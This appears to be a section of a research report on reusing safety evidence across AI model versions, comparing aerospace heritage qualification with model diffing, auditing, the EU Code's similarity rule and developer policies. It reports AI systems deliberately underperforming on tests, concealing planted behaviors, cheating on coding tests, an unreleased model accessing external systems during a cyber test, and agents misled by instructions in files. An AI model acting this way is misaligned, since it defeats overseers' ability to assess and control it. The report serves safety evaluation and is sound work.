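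The ease of testing neural networks is a better argument. A developer can often run the roughly 30,000 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, whereas no rocket has flown that many times. However, new test results are themselves evidence about the new model, so they make the old record less necessary.

A developer can still use the old record to test the successor by saving requests that the predecessor handled, with users' permission, and giving them to the successor. *Alteron* (2026) similarly runs one fixed set of test cases on the original, retrained, distilled and compressed versions of text classifiers. But one answer per request is not enough to find all the changes. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of small Llama and Qwen models and found reliable changes on 21% and 28% of benchmark questions, with gains and losses partly canceling in the average.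 Asking each question once missed 42% of these changes, so the paper recommends collecting at least three answers to each.

Replaying old requests works less well for agents. A saved chat question stays the same whichever model answers it, but a saved agent session is only useful until the new agent does something the original agent didn't. After that, the developer needs a simulated environment that can respond, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

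Another advantage of networks is that developers can record everything inside them, whereas engineers cannot put a probe on every transistor of a flight computer. For each token it processes, Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers after each of its 32 layers, about 131,000 in total, and a developer can save them all. But engineers know what their few probes measure, while developers don't know what most of the network's numbers represent, so the recording is only as useful as the tools for interpreting it.

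A model trained from scratch is just as opaque as a reused one and has no record. This is probably the strongest argument for reuse. In aerospace, the alternative to an old part is often a new design that engineers can analyze, but a developer who rejects an old network usually replaces it with another network. If the two networks do equally well in the same tests, a good record is a reason to prefer the old one.

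The argument helps a developer choose between two models, but it cannot show that either is safe enough. Conventional software, or a person, may be better than both. The old model also loses some of its advantage with every change to its weights, and it may have inherited flaws that a model trained from scratch would avoid.

### Keeping part of a safety case

If developers could tell which parts of a model a change had affected, they could keep the evidence about the rest. Researchers at the University of York hope to make this possible with what they call transfer assurance. It builds on AMLAS, their six-stage method for writing a safety case for a machine learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Picardi and colleagues propose three steps:

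1. The developers write the safety case and build a monitor for each assumption that could stop being true. If they trained a speech recognizer on adult voices, for example, a monitor checks for other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want to improve the model, experts work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining it.
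3. If they do retrain the model, they choose a method that limits the new work. They might freeze most of an image network's layers, retrain the rest, and collect new evidence only for the parts of the argument that changed.

This resembles the aerospace practice of repeating only the heat tests when only the temperature has changed. It makes sense for some kinds of evidence. For example, if the developers showed that 50,000 old photographs had correct labels, retraining does not make those labels wrong.

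Evidence about the model's answers is much harder to keep. Suppose the frozen layers calculate two numbers, and the last layer multiplies them by 2 and 3 and adds the results. If retraining changes the 3 to −3, the second number now counts against an answer that it used to support. The frozen layers haven't changed, but the model may give a different answer for any input where the second number isn't zero.

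So far, transfer assurance is a proposal with illustrations. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring incrementally trained models, the step that would save the most work. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still described the framework as ongoing work. Some of the York researchers helped apply AMLAS itself to a wildfire detector, and an independent team applied it to an emergency braking system. However, AMLAS is mainly meant for networks that learn from labeled examples, not for language models.

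### Comparing a model with its base

Researchers use model diffing to look for what changed between two models. Many of its methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates while processing text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the old activations from the new ones at the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They then translated the average into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of the training.

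The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking yielded words such as "culinary". The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without these results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

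These models were unusually easy cases because each had trained on a single narrow subject. Broad chat training left few or no readable traces. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above the grade for naming the general topic. Commercial training is usually varied, so the method probably works worst on the models developers would most want to use it on.

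Another tool, the crosscoder, represents two models' activations with one shared list of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable subject or behavior. It can pick out features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a modified version to compare models with different architectures. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about this feature, so the tool can find differences that nobody is looking for.

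However, most of the features it flagged did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only two of three runs. The method also struggled in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a heritage argument usually requires. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) attributes this problem to existing crosscoders' insensitivity to subtle changes and proposes a remedy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it is also hard to establish that a feature in a fine-tuned model really comes from the fine-tuning.

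Developers can also compare only what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a third model describe how the answers differed. This worked about as well as a method based on features. It revealed undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. But it missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in the answers to those prompts.

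*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such hidden changes by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word, which can shift before the answers do. It succeeded in some harder cases where an earlier method had failed. Still, all of these tools are better at disproving a claim of similarity than at supporting one, because they may miss an important difference.

### Searching for planted flaws

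Auditing experiments give some idea of how often a search fails. Researchers plant a flaw in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In one experiment from 2025, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. In another, auditors who could only send prompts could not reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both experiments and adds a much larger set of cases.

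Researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behavior. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

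Tools that examined the models' activations did less well. They helped with some of the easier models, but on average made results slightly worse for the models trained most strongly against confessing. In one case, a tool pointed to features about competitive programming problems, a good clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent did not draw that conclusion. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all tools.

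These figures show how little a clean audit may be worth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and the audit never raises a false alarm:

chance of a flaw after a clean audit = 0.2 × (1 − s) / [0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8]

where s is the chance that the audit finds a flaw if there is one. With s = 58%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 10%. With s = 22%, it lowers it only to about 16%.

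A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but every model in the experiment had a planted flaw, and the agent had this information. A real auditor would not, and would have to decide which suspicions to believe. None of the tools compared a model with its base. The results of Minder and colleagues suggest that such a comparison could help considerably, at least after narrow training. If so, a known predecessor is useful even when its record is not, because the auditor can compare the new model with it.

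### An inherited structure with a new use

Comparing models' internals has also shown in some detail what a fine-tuned model inherits. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) examined how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model derived from Llama 3.1, judged whether computer scripts were malicious. The study used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one harmless, with similar suspicious-looking commands in both. Fetterman replaced activations in selected parts of the network to test which parts the decision depended on.

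Much of it depended on a short route from one component in the earliest layer to three components in Layer 12. Interfering with this route removed about 77% of the average margin in favor of "malicious" and reversed 87 of the 293 decisions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the same early component and Layer 12, though different components within that layer carried most of the signal. Security training had apparently adapted an existing structure rather than built a new detector.

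The successor did not keep all of Llama's reliability, so this finding supports a heritage argument less than it seems to. The security model was 100% accurate on one set of scripts, compared with 95.3% for Llama. Fetterman then tested both models on 153 altered scripts that did the same harm as malicious ones the security model had already caught. The security model missed 19 and Llama missed none. In the misses that Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited route still signaled that the script was malicious, but later calculations reversed the signal's effect, much like the change from 3 to −3 in the earlier example.

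Comparing the models gave a partial warning. Fetterman measured how each model's confidence changed when it could no longer use the suspicious commands. For one of seven groups of commands, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, while the security model became more confident. This suggested that training had changed how the model used those commands, and later tests did find misses in that group. But the group accounted for only 4 of the 19 misses, so a developer who relied on this comparison alone would have overlooked the other 15.

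Foundation-Sec was trained from the Llama 3.1 base model, not from the finished Llama assistant, so both models in the study descend from the same base. Their shared route probably comes from that base, but some of their differences could come from Meta's training of its assistant. The altered scripts were also few and deliberately chosen, so the miss rate is not an estimate for real use. Even so, the study shows that a successor can inherit the structure behind a good record without being as reliable.

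### Which claims and which forms of reuse

When a model and its job stay the same, opacity does little to weaken the past record as evidence and mostly makes it more important relative to other evidence. An email sorter that has worked for a year will probably keep working on similar email, whether or not anyone can explain how. The developer should still prefer it to an untried network with equal test scores.

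If a developer puts the same weights to a new use, opacity makes their past record worth less. The developer can't tell whether past success depended on something the new use lacks, such as a person who read every answer before acting on it. Comparing the network's internals with its predecessor's doesn't help, because the two networks are identical.

After fine-tuning, how opacity affects the value of a past record depends on the claim being made. Opacity matters fairly little for a claim that the developer can test directly and often, such as how many known programming tasks the coding agent completes. New results can replace the old record, and the old requests make good tests. Opacity matters most for claims that something rare or hidden is absent, for example that the agent never conceals a mistake. Tests and audits can easily miss such behavior, and nobody can inspect the design to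 rule it out. A developer would have to rely on the predecessor's record for these claims, although retraining may have made it irrelevant.

Continued pretraining and merging make this worse, since they can change a great deal at once and the tools have worked most clearly on narrow fine-tuning. With distillation or training from scratch, the developer can still compare the models' behavior and use crosscoders to compare some features. But the new model inherits no weights to which the old record could apply, so the record mainly supports a claim about the developer's methods.

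## How do developers and regulators carry evidence from one model to the next?

Developers release new versions too often to assess each one from scratch. The nearest AI counterpart to qualification by similarity is a written European Union rule under which an older model's assessment can reduce what a provider has to do for a new one. Developers' own policies mostly cover when a changed model needs a new assessment.

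### The EU's rule for similar models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. An appendix to its safety chapter lets a provider do less for a new model if that model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The provider compares the two models separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

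A model can serve as a reference for a particular risk under three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
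3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" under three more:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
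3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, for example in their propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it has grown.

A higher score counts against the new model because the benchmarks measure capability, and a more capable model can also do more for someone who wants to misuse it.

A provider that meets these conditions no longer has to:

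- have independent outside experts evaluate the model;
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release;
- publish a summary of its report on the model;
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, which the Code otherwise generally requires for a provider's most capable models. For this exemption, the new model must be similarly safe for every risk the provider has identified.

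The provider still has to assess the new model and justify the claim of similarity in its report to the AI Office. A more general rule can save some of this work by letting providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, Campos expects most of the effort to go into Opus. The specific exemptions are narrower, because they mainly reduce outside scrutiny.

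### How the rule compares with qualification by similarity

The table compares the Code with the criteria that Welch set out for flight units.

| | Flight units | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| How somebody checked the old item | By testing it, not by similarity to a still older one | Full risk assessment, or on the market before July 2025 |
| Its past record | Flown or representative of flight units, with no waiver for poor performance | No reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable; no minimum period of use |
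| Documents | Drawings, specifications, test reports and failure history | Enough knowledge of the model, assumed for the provider's own |
| Function and performance | Similar job; old unit met equal or higher requirements | Benchmark scores no higher than the reference's |
| Environment | Old unit went through conditions at least as severe and as long | No materially different way for the risk to lead to harm |
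| Design | Minor variation | No known difference that foreseeably makes the risk materially greater |
| Manufacturing | Same manufacturer, facility, materials and processes | No separate condition |
| Testing | Old tests cover those required for the new unit | New benchmark results for the new model |
| Who checks the comparison | Independent board | AI Office receives the provider's justification |

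The Code is stricter than aerospace practice in one respect. It always requires the provider to have benchmark results for the new model, whereas a few flight units qualify by similarity alone.

The rule is easiest to defend for dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot help anyone design a pathogen, a less capable model probably can't either, however it was trained, much as a component that survives one radiation dose should survive a smaller one. This reasoning doesn't extend to how carefully or honestly a model behaves, because a weaker model can be more careless than a stronger one.

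Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards without making it more capable. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning made a Llama model much less safe but only slightly lowered its score on a general knowledge benchmark. On that benchmark, the fine-tuned model would meet the condition that it score no higher than the reference. Only the third condition, which depends on what the provider knows or could foresee, could rule it out. A provider that had not tested refusals might not know about the change, but it would struggle to call the change unforeseeable because researchers have reported this effect repeatedly since 2023.

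Nothing in the appendix expressly stops a provider from using a similarly safe model as the reference for the next one. Welch's guidelines rule out such chains. Suppose each of ten successors is 2% more capable than its predecessor by some measure, and the provider treats every gain as minor:

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

The tenth successor is then 22% more capable than the original. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the accumulated change. Uncertainty also accumulates across the chain. If each of the ten steps independently has a 95% chance of making the model no worse, the chance that none of them made it worse is about 60%.

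If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code also gives the provider a long time, six months, to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped. By contrast, regulators grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery failures. Other parts of the Code still apply during those six months. The Code gives a serious incident or near miss with a similar model as an example of a reason to update a model's report, so if the reference model has problems, the provider should also check the models similar to it.

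### Has anyone used it?

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that adhering to the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the law. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The underlying rules became enforceable for new models in 2026 and will become so for older ones in 2027, on the timetable in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

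No provider seems to have said publicly that it has used the similarity rule. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because providers send their full reports to the AI Office and the rule removes the duty to publish a summary. At least one organization expected providers to want to use the rule. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe or safer models in its sample safety framework (METR, 2025).

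The AI Office gives some weight to how a model has behaved in use. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, it explained how data on real use can help providers assess risks and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. ECSS similarly treats the service history of spacecraft software as a supplement to other evidence.

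### When somebody changes a model

A signatory to the Code must update its report when something materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power per answer and a new use. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update and a new full assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

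This is close to the aerospace rule that engineers must treat a modified product as new. The main difference is the word "materially", which lets the provider be the first to judge whether its own change is material. The subcontractor on missile test IFT-10 made the same kind of judgment when it classified removing the foam as minor.

Companies often modify models that other companies made. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which accompany the Code, such a company takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations, where 10^25 is the amount of training computation above which the law presumes systemic risk.

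This is a high threshold. Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion more to reach it. The shortest experiments by Guo and colleagues made five passes through 100 examples. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per example, that is 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of the threshold, yet this removed most of the model's refusals.

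Llama-3.1-8B is too small for the systemic-risk duties, so this comparison shows only how little computing power it takes to change a model's behavior. A low threshold would also put legal duties on thousands of small companies that make harmless changes. But at the current threshold, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider under the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, the Code covers part of this gap by requiring the original provider's safeguards to be robust enough against deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning.

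### Developers' own triggers

Under their policies, developers tend to decide when a model needs a new assessment based on how much more capable it has become. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies cover how often to evaluate models.

Anthropic's policy used to have a numerical trigger for fully reassessing models. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as extra computing power, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

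The August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 shows how a developer can rely on a predecessor under such a rule. Anthropic concluded that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. The company ran automated tests on the new model anyway and released it under the same level of protection as Opus 4. This resembles the usual aerospace practice of accepting the old qualification for most purposes and retesting a limited number of items. The argument is stronger than one based only on a clean record, because some of the evidence came from the new model.

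Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, which cover the company's models, how they might cause a catastrophe, and their safeguards. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one. That makes sense if the analysis depends mainly on safeguards around the models, such as filters and monitoring. If it depends on how the models behave, someone has to show that each new model is similar enough to the others to belong in the category.

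Outside experts do not always check such claims. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it firmly commits to this only when both the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the company has significantly redacted the report. An aerospace program would have an independent board review much smaller decisions.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind also used numbers, aiming to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version relies more on judgment. It calls for a further risk assessment when a new version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A new version that stops refusing some requests but gains no capability would not clearly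 meet either condition.

OpenAI's triggers are broader. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers new frontier models and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It can also require a new assessment of a model whose weights haven't changed, if a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned automated tests, supplemented by deeper reviews, to keep up with models it updates without full retraining.

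OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company follows the new laws, lists "insights from other deployed models" as one of many sources for a risk assessment. OpenAI also tests each covered model before release and treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. The company documents foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its case for accepting a risk, which is a good practice for anyone who may later reuse the evidence. The Ariane 5 inquiry similarly recommended that engineers make every restriction on a unit's use explicit.

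By August 2026, OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting them after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI described stricter rules that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A heritage argument is most likely to fail unnoticed at these two points, because each gives the same weights a new use. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which suggests they are more than a formality.

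A developer can also carry evidence forward within a single release, by testing one checkpoint and then releasing a later one. If it keeps training after the last test, it needs a heritage argument before release, showing that the earlier results still apply to the final model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final biological-risk tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

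### What European aviation guidance adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives specific guidance on reusing trained networks in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper that shows the regulator's thinking but is not binding. EASA asks an applicant to assess the impact of reuse before building a trained model into an aircraft system. The applicant compares the model's intended behavior, operating conditions and performance with what the new system needs, and checks that adequate technical documents exist.

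This resembles JPL's compliance matrix, and the need for documents would be a serious obstacle for many models on Hugging Face. For off-the-shelf models, EASA also asks the applicant to analyze functions the new system will not use and prepare to deactivate them. The alignment function that destroyed the first Ariane 5 was a function of this kind.

Developers can sometimes switch off an unused function in a conventional program. A language model that writes code can also write poems and give medical advice, and nobody can cleanly remove these abilities from its weights. The practical way to deactivate a function is to restrict the system around the model, for example by leaving out tools the job does not require.

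### An invented review of the coding agent

The coding agent from the opening example shows how an aerospace-style review might work. The details and scores here are invented. A company's chat model has answered the public's questions for a year, and nobody has reported serious harm. The company trains an adapter on 20,000 examples from its own code. It gives the resulting agent a command line on its engineers' computers, where the agent can change files and run programs without asking.

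The company requires the agent to complete at least 60% of a fixed set of programming tasks. It also requires that the agent destroy something it should have left alone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The table applies the Heritage Readiness Level matrix, which has five risk factors and four measures. Speece and Lewis intended the matrix only for hardware. Each cell gives the agent's score first, then the score for using the unchanged chat model for another year in its old role.

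| Factor | Evidence from the old use | Requirements defined | Compliance | Work needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 / 5 | 5 / 9 | 1 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 4 / 8 |
| Performance | 5 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| Manufacturing | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Environment | 9 / 9 | 5 / 5 | 1 / 9 | 1 / 9 | 4 / 8 |
| Program controls | 9 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 6 / 9 |
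| Average | 7.4 / 7.4 | 6.6 / 7.4 | 2.6 / 8.2 | 3.4 / 8.2 | 5.0 / 7.8 |

The reasons for the agent's scores are as follows:

- **Design:** The company has the old model's exact weights but cannot explain what they do (5). It has specified the agent's tools, but not which of the old behaviors must survive fine-tuning (5). Nobody has tested whether they did (1). Running the old tests on both models and repairing any lost refusals is a moderate amount of work (5).
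- **Performance:** The year of use is a real record, but users report only some failures (5). Both new requirements are clear (9). The company has no results for either (1), and demonstrating the second will take tens of thousands of tasks (1).
- **Manufacturing:** The company has the chat model's training data, code and logs (9), and a written recipe for the adapter (9). The team and software are the same, but nobody has checked the new examples for hidden errors, and the company has trained with only one random seed (5). Fixing both is moderate work (5).
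- **Environment:** Logs show what people asked the chat model (9). The company has listed the folders and networks that the agent can reach, but not the kinds of text it may find there (5). The old model never ran a command, so compliance is unknown (1). The company has to build a realistic copy of its systems for testing (1).
- **Program controls:** Records show who used the chat model and what its filters blocked (9). The company has decided that some commands need a person's approval, but not which ones (5). The old logging still works, but nothing blocks a dangerous command or stops the agent in the middle of a task (5). Adding both is moderate work (5).

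The unchanged model does not get a perfect score either. Nobody can explain its weights, and its performance is uncertain because people partly disagree about what makes a good chat answer and users don't notice some bad answers. The company should have people grade a sample of its answers. The environment's requirements are only partly defined because users may ask different things next year. The model's other scores are 9 because nothing changes.

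On the guide's scale, the agent's 5.0 means that it meets some requirements and needs a moderate amount of extra work. That rating seems too generous, because nobody has ever seen this model run a command. The first measure contributes 37 of the agent's 100 points, but it concerns only the old use and is therefore the same for both models. Better logs of old conversations would raise the total without making the agent any safer. The compliance column separates the two cases much more clearly, with 2.6 for the agent and 8.2 for the unchanged model.

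### One bad score among twenty

Suppose the company does all the work and raises every score to 9 except one. The agent can still reach the server that holds the only backups, so it scores 1 for compliance under program controls. The average is

(19 × 9 + 1) / 20 = 8.6

This is close to a perfect score, even though the agent could delete the company's data together with the backups. Ariane 5's reference system might have scored nearly as well. If a reviewer had given it a 1 because the specification left out the trajectory, a 1 because nobody had shown that the unit would work on that trajectory, and eighteen 9s, the average would have been 8.2.

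Another kind of average does not fix this. Multiplying the twenty scores and taking the twentieth root gives low scores more influence, but the result is still about 8.1:

(9^19 × 1)^(1/20) ≈ 8.1

It would be better if a single compliance score of 1 stopped the release, whatever the average, until somebody removes the problem or restricts the use. The company could then use the average to choose between candidates that have passed. This fits the decision gates of Lewis and Speece, where a good result at one gate does not make up for a bad one at another.

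### What the reviewers should ask for

The low scores point to most of the tests that the agent needs:

1. **Old tests on both models.** The company runs its chat tests on the original and the fine-tuned model, with at least three answers to each question, and compares each kind of failure separately. It repeats the comparison with a second training seed.
2. **Harmful requests with the command line connected.** A model that refuses in chat may still comply when it can act.
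3. **Misleading text in files and web pages.** The agent will read text that nobody has checked, and some of it may contain instructions meant to misdirect the agent.
4. **About 30,000 independent tasks in a sandbox without a destructive action.** By the 3/n rule, this would show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The tasks must represent the real work, and a program should compare the files before and after each one, because the agent's own report is not enough.
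5. **A command filter, tested on this agent's own mistakes.** By the same rule, the filter would have to stop all of about 300 dangerous commands to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

The fourth test is probably practical to run. At ten minutes per task, 30,000 tasks take 5,000 hours, or about 50 hours with 100 copies of the agent running at once. The hard part is writing enough varied tasks that resemble real work, since 30,000 runs of the same ten tasks would show very little.

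The reviewers can accept some of the old results, though mostly not as evidence that the agent is safe:

| Old result | Accept it? |
|---|---|
| Checks of the chat model's training data | Yes, because fine-tuning does not change those data |
| Checksum and origin of the original weights | Yes, as proof of which model the company started from |
| Tests of the serving system | Yes, if the agent runs on the same one, plus a check that it loads the adapter correctly |
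| Known flaws of the chat model | Yes, as a list of things to test again |
| Saved user requests | Yes, as test questions, if the users agreed |
| The chat model's refusal rate | Only as a baseline for comparison |
| The old content filter's success rate | No, because the agent may make different mistakes |
| A year without reports of serious harm | Not as evidence about commands, because the chat model never ran any |

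The EU's similarity rule would probably not help this company, even if it wanted to sell the agent and its chat model were large enough to count as a systemic risk. A command line gives a model new ways to cause harm, and training on code may raise its scores on programming and hacking benchmarks. The EU Code also lists further training and new tools as examples of changes that can require a new assessment. Both the Code and the aerospace rules would call for new tests of this agent.
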